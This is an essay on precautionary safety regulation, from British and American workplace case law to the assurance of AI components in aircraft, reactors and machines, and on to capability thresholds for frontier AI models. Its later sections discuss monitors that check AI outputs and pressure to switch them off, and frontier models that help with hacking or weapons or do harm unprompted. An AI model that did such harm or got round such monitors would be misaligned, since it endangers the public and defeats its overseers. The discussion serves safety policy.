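The leading case is *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993). Inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in two cooling towers on one of the museum's buildings. The charge followed an inspection of the museum's water cooling plant, according to Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament. Nobody had caught the disease. The museum argued that the prosecution hadn't established any actual risk to the public.

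The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. Lord Justice Steyn held that "risks" had its ordinary meaning, which includes a possibility of danger. He added that the museum's narrower reading would have made section 3 harder to enforce and weakened the inspectors' powers to issue notices. The prosecution had to prove that the museum had exposed people to the possibility of harm, but it didn't have to prove that any visitor had fallen ill.

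*R v Chargot* (2008) concerned what a prosecutor can infer from an accident. A worker, Shaun Riley, died in 2003 when the dumper truck he was driving tipped over and buried him in soil. Nobody saw it happen, and investigators never established the precise cause, according to CMS's *R v Chargot*. The employer argued that the prosecution had to identify exactly what it had done wrong.

The House of Lords, then the highest British court, disagreed. Its reasoning appears in the Court of Appeal's *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009). The law requires employers to achieve a result, that people are not exposed to risk, and the prosecution has to prove only that the employer didn't achieve it. When someone has been injured at work, Lord Hope said, "the facts will speak for themselves", at least enough to require an answer from the employer. If there has been no injury, the prosecution must identify the particular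 risk and prove how the employer failed.

The objection is partly right, because an accident makes the prosecutor's job much easier. But an accident isn't always enough to convict, since the employer can still answer the case. Lord Hope also excluded trivial or fanciful risks, and cited the case of a headmaster who was convicted after a child fell from a playground step but had his conviction overturned by the Court of Appeal.

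The *EGS* case shows how much an accident can help a prosecution. In 2006 a nine-year-old boy leaned through a 16-centimetre gap beside a closed electric gate and pressed the exit button inside. The gate opened, narrowing the gap to about 11 centimetres and crushing him. The trial judge dismissed the main charge against the company that had installed the gate's electrical parts, partly because no standard prohibited putting the button there. The Court of Appeal allowed the charge to proceed, holding that the prosecution had to prove only that the risk was real and more than trivial, not that anyone would have recognised it.

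### Who has to prove what was practicable

In most criminal cases the prosecution must prove every element of the offence. Section 40 of the 1974 Act makes an exception for duties limited to what is "practicable" or "reasonably practicable". Once the prosecution has proved that the defendant exposed people to a risk, the defendant must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. HSE's *Proving the offence* explains that the defendant need only prove this on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not.

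Section 40 matters a great deal where there is no risk target. Without it, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that another precaution was worth its cost, although the firm often holds most of the information about the cost and the technical details. Under section 40, a firm that never considered alternatives will struggle to defend itself.

Reversing the burden of proof is a serious step in criminal law, because a court may convict a firm even if it isn't sure that the firm could have done more. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that the reversed burden in section 40 was justified, necessary and proportionate. HSE nevertheless advises prosecutors to bring evidence of what the defendant could have done, partly because they may not be able to add it after presenting their case.

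Approved codes of practice make the duty less vague. If a prosecutor proves that a firm didn't follow a relevant part of such a code, the court treats this as proof of a breach unless the firm shows that it met the requirement in another way. Much as with the FAA's guidance on rotors, the firm may choose another method but has to justify it.

American law leaves more of the burden on the government. OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, can cite an employer under the "general duty clause" when no specific standard covers a hazard. A letter from OSHA (2003) lists what it must prove:

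- The employer failed to keep the workplace free of a hazard to which its employees were exposed.
- The hazard was recognised.
- The hazard was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.
- There was a feasible and useful way to correct it.

The words "likely to cause" mean OSHA doesn't have to wait for an injury, though an injury doesn't prove a violation by itself. In *Marshall v. L E Myers Company*, a federal appeals court accepted that a death indicates a potential for injury but held that it didn't prove the employer had left a recognised hazard in place. In *Champlin Petroleum Company v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, another appeals court required the government to show that feasible measures would have materially reduced the likelihood of such an injury.

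These elements can be hard to prove when a hazard is new. OSHA has to show that the hazard was recognised, and an industry may not recognise a danger it has not studied. The Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* says that "constructive" recognition is enough, meaning that the employer should have known about the hazard. An employer that knows a specific standard is inadequate can't use compliance with it as a defence. But these rules help only if someone already has evidence of the danger.

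The British approach suits new hazards better because the firm has to explain why it couldn't do more, but the American approach better protects firms from an inspector's unsupported opinion. If a regulator can order a firm to stop work immediately, as in Britain, a quick appeal to people who can examine new test results is an important safeguard.

### A missing precaution and an inadequate one

All these tools work best when a precaution is plainly absent. An inspector can see that a saw has no guard, that two pipes run side by side, or that a ship has no lifeboats. The objection still holds for precautions that are present but inadequate, because it is much harder to see that a guard will break under load or that a fire barrier will fail after forty minutes.

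Tests can sometimes reveal a weakness in a precaution, as fire endurance tests did for Thermo-Lag, a fire wrap used in US nuclear plants. But there may be no practical way to test whether precautions against errors in aircraft software, or against a single fault disabling several backups, are good enough.

In other cases the evidence is visible but nobody understands it. Anyone could have measured the gap beside the electric gate and seen that the button was within a child's reach. The head of the installation company saw the gap but didn't recognise the danger. An HSE specialist said after the accident that the button should have been at least 85 centimetres from the gate or pillar, but common practice at the time was to put it on the pillar.

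Even after an accident, experts may disagree about whether a design was inadequate. Pump Court's *Risk not want not* (2015) describes the conviction of a company that designed road layouts at London Luton Airport, where a lorry killed a woman on a crossing. The gap in the guard rail was too wide and there were no "give way" marks, so people could step out where a lorry driver couldn't see them. The prosecution's own experts disagreed on various points, and the Court of Appeal held that the jury was entitled to decide. The missing marks were easy to see in advance, but how much the wide gap mattered depended on where pedestrians and lorries would be.

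The court also convicted the airport's operator of failing to comply with an improvement notice from September 2009 to May 2010. A notice protects people only if the recipient obeys it, so HSE suggests that inspectors return just before the deadline and immediately after it.

A simple calculation shows how much an accident can reveal about precautions that look adequate. Suppose half of all factories have a good barrier, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year, and half have a poor one, with a 1 in 100 chance. Nobody can tell the barriers apart by looking. If a factory then has an accident, the probability that its barrier is poor becomes

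0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) = 0.91, or 91%

An accident is strong evidence that a factory's barrier is poor, but a factory with a poor barrier would run for an average of 100 years before having one. A year without an accident lowers the probability that the barrier is poor only from 50% to 49.8%. A regulator would do much better to test the barriers, or to make the owners test them and keep the results.

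### The same flood precaution, before and after

Judgements made after an accident are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know that something happened to think it was easier to predict than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how this bias affects decisions about precautions.

In one experiment, participants considered whether a city should pay someone to watch a bridge where debris could block the river and flood a neighbour's property. One group considered the question at an imaginary administrative hearing, before any flood. A second group read parallel evidence presented as a trial, after a flood, and decided whether the city had been negligent. A third group also judged the city after the flood, but with instructions designed to reduce hindsight bias.

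| Group | Share who favoured the precaution or found the city negligent without it |
|---|---|
| Before the flood | 24% |
| After the flood | 57% |
| After the flood, with instructions to counter hindsight | 56% |

Participants who knew about the flood also gave higher estimates of how likely it had been. Raising such an estimate after a disaster can be reasonable, as in the barrier example. But a court deciding negligence has to judge what the city should have done with the information it had, and that information was essentially the same in all three groups.

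The experiment used hypothetical cases, and a real jury would hear witnesses and deliberate for longer. It also doesn't show which group was right about the bridge. The people who judged the risk beforehand may have been too relaxed, so a regulator who decides before an accident could also require too little. Still, the result is a good reason not to leave the whole decision until after an accident, because a city could then lose in court over a policy that three-quarters of people would have approved at the time.

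A specific requirement reduces this problem. If a rule had required a bridge watcher, a court would only have to ask whether there was one. Where the rule is general, a written record made before the accident helps. Procter advises engineers to set out which threats they considered, which precautions were available, which of those were reasonable, and how the company would keep them working. Procter adds that due diligence doesn't require engineers to be right, as long as their decision was reasonable. A regulator can also read the record and object to it before an accident happens.

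### When liability after harm fails

Some economists would rather rely on the threat of being sued. If a firm has to pay for all the harm it causes, it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no regulator has to work out which precautions those are. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared this approach with regulation beforehand and identified four considerations:

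- **Knowledge.** Liability has the advantage if firms understand their own risks and precautions better than a regulator does, as they often do.
- **Ability to pay.** Regulation has the advantage if the harm could exceed what the firm owns, because the firm can't lose more than that.
- **Escape from suit.** Regulation has the advantage if victims may never sue, for example because the harm is spread thinly, appears years later or is hard to trace to one firm.
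- **Administrative cost.** Liability is usually cheaper to run, since the legal system has to act only when harm occurs, while a regulator has to inspect firms that would never have had an accident.

The second of these, that a firm may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, is the most important for disasters. Suppose a firm worth £2 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing £100 million of harm. The expected harm is £100,000 a year, but the firm can pay only £2 million, so its expected liability is £2,000 a year. A precaution that prevents the accident for £30,000 a year is worthwhile for everyone else, but the firm would lose £28,000 a year by taking it.

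Raising the damages doesn't help, because the firm can't pay more than it has. Fining the firm before an accident can work. If an inspector visits in one year out of five and always notices the missing precaution, any fine above £140,000 makes it cheaper for the firm to comply, and the firm can afford a fine of about that size. The regulator has to know which precaution to require, but it doesn't have to wait for an accident that would bankrupt the firm.

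Compulsory insurance is the usual alternative. An insurer that could pay £100 million would charge the firm for the risk, and might lower the premium if the firm took the precaution. But the insurer would have to check the precaution and estimate its effect, which is much the same difficulty a regulator faces. Few insurers would offer unlimited cover for a disaster whose probability nobody can estimate.

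Shavell favoured using regulation and liability together. A regulator will miss some dangers that a firm knows about, and liability gives the firm a reason to deal with them. He thought that complying with the regulations shouldn't automatically protect a firm from liability. If it did, the firm would have no reason to do more than the regulations require.

### Deciding the details in advance

A regulator that acts before harm must still choose between a detailed requirement (a rule) and a general one (a standard). Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by when someone decides what the law requires. With a rule, such as a speed limit, lawmakers decide before people act, whereas with a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court or official decides afterwards.

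"Afterwards" here means after the person has acted, which may be long before any harm. An inspector who orders a factory to stop using a dangerous machine is applying a standard to something the owner has already done, and may do so before any worker is hurt. People who object that only an accident can reveal a breach are treating the time of the act and the time of the harm as the same.

Kaplow's main comparison is about cost. A rule costs more to write, because someone has to study the problem in advance. A standard costs more each time someone uses it, because firms have to predict how an official will interpret it, often with paid advice, and the official then has to work out the answer. If a rule costs R more to write and saves an amount s each time someone applies it, the rule is cheaper when

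number of uses × s > R

If a detailed rule costs £2 million to develop and saves £10,000 each time it is used, it pays for itself after 200 uses. This favours detailed rules for machine guards, handrails and other precautions that thousands of firms need in nearly the same form. A general standard makes more sense for an unusual chemical plant or a one-off reactor.

Detailed rules can also improve behaviour, because a firm that finds a standard too expensive to interpret may guess what it requires. But a rule written too early may require the wrong thing. The NRC nearly made this mistake with its draft requirement for fresh water in fire hoses. A regulator facing a new hazard can begin with a general duty, use notices and refusals to deal with the worst cases, and publish specific requirements once the same questions keep coming up. Preferably, it would publish them sooner than the FAA published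 its guidance on rotor fragments.

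## AI components in aircraft, reactors and machines

Regulators had precautionary requirements for aircraft, reactors and machines long before manufacturers wanted to add AI to these products. Most of this AI uses machine learning. Engineers produce a trained model by adjusting thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, until the program gives good answers on a set of examples, instead of writing the rules it follows. In a presentation of its AI roadmap, the FAA (2024) distinguishes between "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in service, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

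Learned AI can be as repeatable as any other program. It is useful for tasks that conventional engineering can't readily handle, such as interpreting a camera image in poor visibility, but showing that it is safe is difficult.

### Neither test results nor code review

Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, estimate that models for common classification tasks misclassify between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 inputs, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4. The target at level 4 is no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, and even the best of these models would fail ten times as often.

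The comparison is rough because an error on one image isn't necessarily a failure of the safety function. A camera takes many pictures of the same pedestrian, and an error on one of them may do no harm. But if the model has never learned to recognise a person carrying a ladder, it may be wrong in every picture.

An average error rate is also weak evidence of how a model performs in rare conditions, such as unusual weather or a partly failed sensor. By the 3/n bound, showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 in dense fog would take 300,000 independent, failure-free trials in dense fog. If the developer then retrains the model, the new version has no test record.

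Conventional aircraft software has a similar problem with test evidence, and the industry responded by controlling how programmers work. They must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and their tests must exercise the whole program. These controls don't work for a neural network, which is built from layers of simple connected units. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the units to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. A reviewer also can't trace an individual weight to a requirement. The FAA accepts on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assurance "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

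### Designing for a wrong answer

The common response is to treat the model much as the FAA treats a bursting rotor, by assuming that it fails and designing the rest of the machine to cope. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that engineers should expect models to fail and should concentrate on whether the fail-safe measures around them work. In practice, the designer goes through these steps:

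1. Decide which states the machine must never enter, and what it should do instead, such as stop or close a valve.
2. Assume that the model gives the most harmful output it can, at the worst moment.
3. Provide a conventional system that detects the danger and makes the machine safe without using the model.
4. Show that the model can't block or delay that system.
5. Let the model do what is left, such as advising people or controlling the machine within fixed limits.

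The third step is the important one, because engineers can develop and test the conventional system under existing standards.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from two international standards bodies, describes three main ways to arrange the parts of a system that includes an AI model. A monitor can switch from the model to a conventional backup when it detects something unsafe. A supervisor can restrict the model to a set of safe actions, for example by capping a robot's speed. Or several models can vote. A designer can combine all three, but voting is the weakest because models that learned from the same data may make the same mistakes.

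For a model with a monitor,

chance of an uncaught error = chance that the model is wrong × chance that the monitor misses it

If the model is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and a conventional monitor misses 1 in 100 of those errors, one decision in 100,000 is wrong and uncaught. The designer has to measure the monitor's miss rate on cases where the model fails, because the same conditions, such as fog, may cause both to fail. If the monitor is good enough even when the model is always wrong, the designer doesn't need to know how reliable the model is.

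Monitors can also raise false alarms. If a model makes ten decisions a second and the monitor wrongly rejects one in 1,000, it will interrupt the machine about every 100 seconds. The owner will soon want to switch the monitor off or make it less sensitive. Adler and Klaes note that stopping the machine in the wrong situation can also be dangerous.

### A hydrogen leak on a ship

In a recent design for refuelling ships with hydrogen, the AI model has no role in the safety function. Hydrogen is colourless and odourless, ignites easily, and can burn in air once its concentration reaches 4%. When the sensors detect that level, a conventional emergency shutdown automatically closes the valves and stops the pumps.

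*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system designed to warn operators of a leak earlier, because a shutdown is expensive and disruptive. Seven small neural networks estimate the size of the leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings, and the system averages the results. A second model forecasts how the gas will spread, with an uncertainty range. Operators can then slow the refuelling or turn on ventilation. The AI only makes recommendations, and the shutdown doesn't depend on it.

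Flehmig and colleagues classify their system using the six usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but can't make decisions automatically, as in diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps engineers develop the safety-related system, which can then make automatic decisions using what the AI produced |
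| B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety-related system, with no such automatic decisions |
| C | Is outside the safety function but could affect it indirectly |
| D | Is outside the safety function and can't affect it, because of sufficient separation and control |

The report also divides AI into three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology fully under existing safety standards, and Class II only partly. The existing techniques don't work for Class III. The classes matter less at level D, where the AI has no part in the conventional safety function and existing measures protect that function. Flehmig and colleagues put their system at this level.

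The test data for the networks came from 22 experiments and 10 computer simulations of leaks in a channel 5.8 metres long. The average error in the estimated leak rate was 0.052 grams per second, for leaks of up to 1.27 grams per second. But the networks severely underestimated leaks above 1 gram per second because they had few examples of them, so their forecasts are likely to understate the danger when it is greatest.

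With the estimated leak rate, the forecast concentration was wrong by an average of 2.5 percentage points, more than half the 4% limit. The errors may be smaller near 4%, because the average reading in the test data was about 10%. When Flehmig and colleagues tested the second model's uncertainty ranges, those meant to contain 95% of readings contained 99%. The ranges were suitably cautious but averaged 12.8 percentage points wide, so an operator may often see a range that includes both harmless and flammable concentrations.

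The seven networks also show the limits of duplication. They started from different random weights but learned from the same few large leaks, so averaging their outputs couldn't remove the bias they shared. The design treats disagreement among the networks as a warning sign, but the shared bias can lead them to agree on a wrong answer.

The main strength of the design is that the shutdown is separate, so these errors can't stop it from working. The level D classification is more debatable. Operators can also trigger the shutdown by hand, and they might wait if the forecast is reassuring, which is arguably the indirect effect in the definition of level C. The forecast also isn't an independent check on the shutdown, since both use the same sensors.

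Flehmig and colleagues also propose a filter for faulty sensor data and a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, but they say both still need a concrete implementation. They present the system as a proof of concept that is not ready for use on a ship.

### Aircraft regulators start with low-risk uses

In commercial aviation, AI mostly helps people plan flights and inspect aircraft and rarely controls the aircraft, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation*. Aviation standards assign software a level according to the worst effect of a failure: catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C) or minor (D). EASA has reinforced the pattern of limited use by saying that it will initially accept machine learning only where no component containing it is at level A or B.

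The FAA considers AI components case by case. One of its first cases was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to pilots. Collins chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence to require without endangering anyone. The company described the training data, the conditions in which the network would operate and the test results, and the FAA agreed on a method of showing compliance.

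Bezzecchi and colleagues call the project a valuable pathfinder, though one of them works for Collins. The project's network only suggests altitudes, so it is little guide to how the FAA would treat a network that could crash an aircraft. Still, starting with harmless functions is a sensible way to learn which kinds of evidence are useful.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service. Developers won't be able to use it above level C. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and at the time the two bodies hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page later listed the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

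The FAA is concerned that the standard concentrates on how developers build a model rather than on how the finished model performs. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar complaint about conventional software standards. The FAA has a good case, because nobody has much experience of which development practices make a model reliable in flight. But measurements of the finished model will be weakest for rare conditions, so the FAA will probably need evidence about both development and performance.

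EASA is further ahead in writing general rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

EASA also classifies AI by how much people are involved. Level 1 AI assists people, Level 2 AI can act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the A to D scale for software, so a Level 1 assistant could still be dangerous if pilots rely on wrong advice from it. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that covers Level 3 for the first time. The draft is exploratory and does not approve anything, but it includes operations where the human is remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

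EASA applies the same logic as the hydrogen design to AI tools used by aviation organisations. According to EASA (2026), a tool may need no special approval if something else fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, scrutiny should increase with the risk. EASA also warns that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

A conventional monitor could eventually let AI models do more in flight. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report published in June 2026, considers such monitors, along with plans for what the aircraft should do when the AI fails. It concludes that safety-critical uses still need significant advances in assurance and certification.

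### Reactors and the general safety standards

Outside aviation, the older standards mostly discouraged AI. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, found that IEC 61508 did not recommend AI for functions at level 2 or above. The reasons were that AI might make software harder to understand, predict and test, and harder to show free of design faults. Standards for railways, process plants and machinery were similar, as was IEC 60880, which covers computer systems in nuclear power plants.

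This caution was reasonable, but it gave developers no way to show that a particular use was acceptable. Sovrano and Masetti expected Europe to harmonise or replace IEC 61508 by 2024. ISO/IEC TR 5469 came out that year, but it contains only advice, not requirements. Its intended successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a draft when Flehmig and colleagues wrote in 2026.

For US reactors, the NRC's policy on digital controls already covers much of the problem. Its assumption of a common-cause failure would apply equally to a protection system that contains a trained model, however well the model performed in tests. If an applicant argued that the failure would add little risk, there seems to be little reason to assume a lower failure rate for a neural network than for other software.

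That leaves more room for AI that helps people run a reactor but has no role in protecting it. Sovrano and Masetti mention using it to detect anomalies and manage the fuel in the core. The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in 2024, but these are not binding.

### European rules for machinery and high-risk AI

European machinery standards require designers to deal with hazards in a fixed order. They must first remove or limit the hazard, for example by fitting a weaker motor, then add protection such as a light barrier that stops the machine, and only then rely on warnings. This works well with AI, because designers don't have to prove that the model controlling a robot arm is reliable if the arm is too weak to injure anyone.

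Adler and Klaes explained in 2022 that the standards supporting the EU's Machinery Directive assumed explicitly programmed software. A manufacturer could therefore hardly show compliance when a machine-learning model performed a safety function, even if the model made the machine safer.

Under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, control systems whose behaviour evolves must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. This is a good precautionary requirement because an inspector doesn't need to understand a robot's model to test whether the robot stays inside its permitted area. An outside body must also assess safety components that use self-evolving machine learning.

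The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, adds requirements for "high-risk" AI, including AI safety components in products that already need outside assessment. Developers must manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical limit. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the Act doesn't require a conventional backup even where one would be practical.

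As adopted, the Act applied these requirements to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this by up to a year, to August 2028, partly because the supporting standards were late. For aircraft, Article 108 of the Act instead amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the requirements apply through aviation rules, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 for this purpose.

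### When no simpler system can check the camera

The hydrogen design works because a simple sensor can measure the danger directly. A camera-based system may have no similarly simple way to detect danger. Conventional logic can't reliably tell a cyclist from a shadow, which is usually why the designer chose a trained model.

A driver is an unreliable backup for a car that can steer itself. In May 2016 a Tesla using its Autopilot feature drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing its driver, Joshua Brown. Dobbe cites the NTSB's finding that the system could not identify the crossing lorry and was not designed to. The car's design also let the driver stop paying attention for long periods, and a person who has had nothing to do for an hour is poorly placed to catch a sudden mistake.

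Sometimes the designer can give the backup an easier question. A laser scanner can't recognise a cyclist, but it can detect that something is in the way. Suppose a robot in a work yard has a scanner that reliably detects objects up to 5 metres away. The distance it needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t its reaction time and a its braking rate. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 4.8 metres to stop from 3.5 metres per second, so the scanner can protect people standing in its path. At 10 metres per second it needs 30 metres, and the robot depends on its camera.

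A speed limit makes a simple backup possible for a robot in an open yard, but the robot does less work. It will also stop for floating plastic bags, and a cyclist can still ride into it. Adler and Klaes make the general point that simple protections often reduce performance unnecessarily, whereas a robot that steers around people must predict where they will go. Its designer may not have thought of every kind of moving object in the yard.

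Separation can help by changing the robot's surroundings instead of the robot. If a fence keeps cyclists out, the robot doesn't need to recognise them. Dobbe similarly suggests using a vision system only where its errors can't lead to a hazard. Such restrictions are easy to apply in a warehouse but much harder on a public road.

A second camera in a different position protects against a dirty lens or a broken cable, but if both cameras feed the same model, it may miss the same things in both images. A sensor that works differently is better, although it has its own weaknesses. An infrared camera, for example, detects people by their warmth, so thick clothing may hide them.

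Two different models may also help, but the designer shouldn't multiply their error rates, because an obstacle that is hard for one model is often hard for another.

Few measurements show how large the gain would be for a particular camera system. Voting reduced failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment with AI-written programs, but those programs processed simulated radar data, not images. A designer who relies on two vision models would have to measure how often they fail together, especially in bad conditions, and would again face a shortage of rare cases.

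Adler and Klaes recommend an assurance case, a written argument that links each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. For the infrared camera, it would state what clothing workers may wear, and an inspector could check whether they comply. An assurance case makes hidden assumptions visible, but it can't show how often an unforeseen object will appear.

In some uses, the machine must act on something that only the model can recognise, and it has no safe way to slow down or stop. Separation and duplication can reduce the risk in these cases, but they can't make safety independent of the model's reliability, as the hydrogen shutdown does. A regulator should refuse such a use unless its benefits justify a risk that nobody can measure well. If it approves the use, it should say openly that it is accepting that risk.

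## Precautions that could be required of general-purpose AI models

The designer of an AI system for a ship taking on hydrogen knows what the system is for and which accident to prevent. A general-purpose AI model may write software, explain chemistry and operate a computer, and its developer can't foresee everything people will ask it to do. Researchers call the most capable of these models frontier models. They fear that one will help somebody attack computer systems or make a biological weapon, or will do serious harm without being asked to.

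### The dispute over numbers

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed stating such limits as risk targets. For example, the chance that criminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. A limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. A fair criticism of precautionary rules in a field that changes this fast is that they lock in today's safety measures before anyone knows whether they are the right ones. Risk targets avoid this problem.

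But Koessler and her co-authors also considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to settle a decision, and warned that a risk limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. They advised companies to use risk targets mainly to decide which model abilities should trigger extra safeguards, and then to rely on those triggers.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that risk thresholds should be quantitative even under uncertainty, so that people can tell when they are getting close to one. They would combine test results and other evidence in a Bayesian network, which maps how each probability depends on others, and update it as new evidence arrives.

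Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried the calculation for hacking. For each kind of attack,

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

and the harm due to AI is the increase in this figure, added up over all kinds of attack. Starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, they calculated that public access to the most advanced models could add about $68 billion. They compared this with $1 billion, a figure from California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk. To get below it, a company would have to restrict access until the added harm fell to about 1/68, or 1.5%, of its level under public access. On their figures, only keeping the model inside the company clearly achieves this. Access for vetted customers might, if audits showed that the safeguards worked.

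These figures are much less certain than they look. The $500 billion could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the researchers assumed the effect of each kind of access. They left out the benefit of defenders using AI, and the Californian figure applies to a single incident, not a year's total. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge these limits and make a strong claim only about public access, for which the figure exceeds $1 billion even with the lowest estimate of cybercrime. The calculation is useful for comparing ways to release a model, but it would work poorly as a pass-or-fail test because a company could change the result for vetted access by choosing different assumptions.

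The same method produced no number for biological weapons. An attacker has to complete a series of stages, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Existing tests mostly measure whether a model supplies useful information, and provide little evidence about the stages that depend on physical work and practical skill. Suppose there are six stages, and a model raises the chance of completing the first from 20% to 80%, making the whole attack four times as likely to succeed. If the chance at each of the other stages is 50%, the attacker now succeeds 1 time in 40, but if it is 10%, the attacker succeeds 1 time in 125,000. Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a common quantitative threshold.

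The calculation may also omit some harms. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers can list most of the ways a system fails. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can do this for frontier AI, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the list of possible events is incomplete. A total that covers only the harms people have imagined is, at best, too low by an unknown amount.

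Carpenter and colleagues still favour numerical estimates. They suggest that one group should write detailed accounts of imaginary catastrophes and that insurance underwriters should separately estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Their model is a US terrorism insurance programme, in which the government describes an imaginary attack and insurers estimate their losses from it. The insurers assume the attack happens, just as an aircraft designer assumes a disc breaks. A regulator could use such a scenario to test a precaution without estimating how likely the scenario is.

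The incomplete list of possible harms is a problem for precautionary rules too, since regulators can't require a precaution designed for a harm nobody has thought of. But some precautions help whatever the cause. For example, a model without access to a power station's computers can't damage them at a criminal's request, by mistake or for a reason nobody predicted.

### Capability thresholds

For now, most companies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises to add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking, for example, covers a model that can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Nobody has to estimate how many people will attempt such attacks, because the threshold only determines which models need safeguards, much as the FAA's rule on separating aircraft systems applies to planes with more than 60 passenger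 seats.

A model's abilities are hard to measure. The EU's AI Act uses the amount of computation that went into training a model, which is easier to measure but only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. Companies write their own definitions of ability, and these differ. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's framework no longer had a hacking threshold, so it required no precautions for Mythos Preview's hacking ability, but Anthropic chose to limit the model to selected organisations.

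Thresholds can also be worded too loosely to apply. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic admitting that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic added that, if the upper threshold was read literally, "many models already" gave significant help, and that it would probably revise the text.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) make a more basic criticism of capability thresholds in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A model's abilities show that harm is possible, but the risk also depends on who has access to the model and how well potential victims defend themselves. Because a threshold isn't tied to a particular accident, it is hard to say whether a given safeguard is enough. Companies also apply thresholds unevenly, some as a signal to stop and others as a trigger for a list of safeguards. Many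 leave out a safety margin, although tests can understate what a model can do and better tools may later improve it.

Some companies judge a new model by how much risk it adds to that of models already available, including competitors' models. If each new model is allowed to be up to 10% riskier than the one before, the risk after ten releases could reach about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰), even though every release met the test.

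*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18% and the best was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Companies often promised to develop safeguards instead of naming them, and used phrases such as "may consider", which make it hard to tell whether they have kept a promise. The scores don't measure what the companies did in practice. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so the low scores weren't only due to the difficulty of the subject.

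Capability thresholds are a reasonable way to decide when a model needs more protection, but they are of little use unless the company also says what the protection will be. The obvious candidates are separation, duplication and shielding, which aircraft and reactor designers already use.

### Isolating a model under test

A company testing how well a model can hack should do so in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from everything the model could damage. This is separation in almost the same sense as in a nuclear plant. Limits on permissions protect in a similar way once the model is in use. For example, an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) can't misspend money from an account it has no access to.

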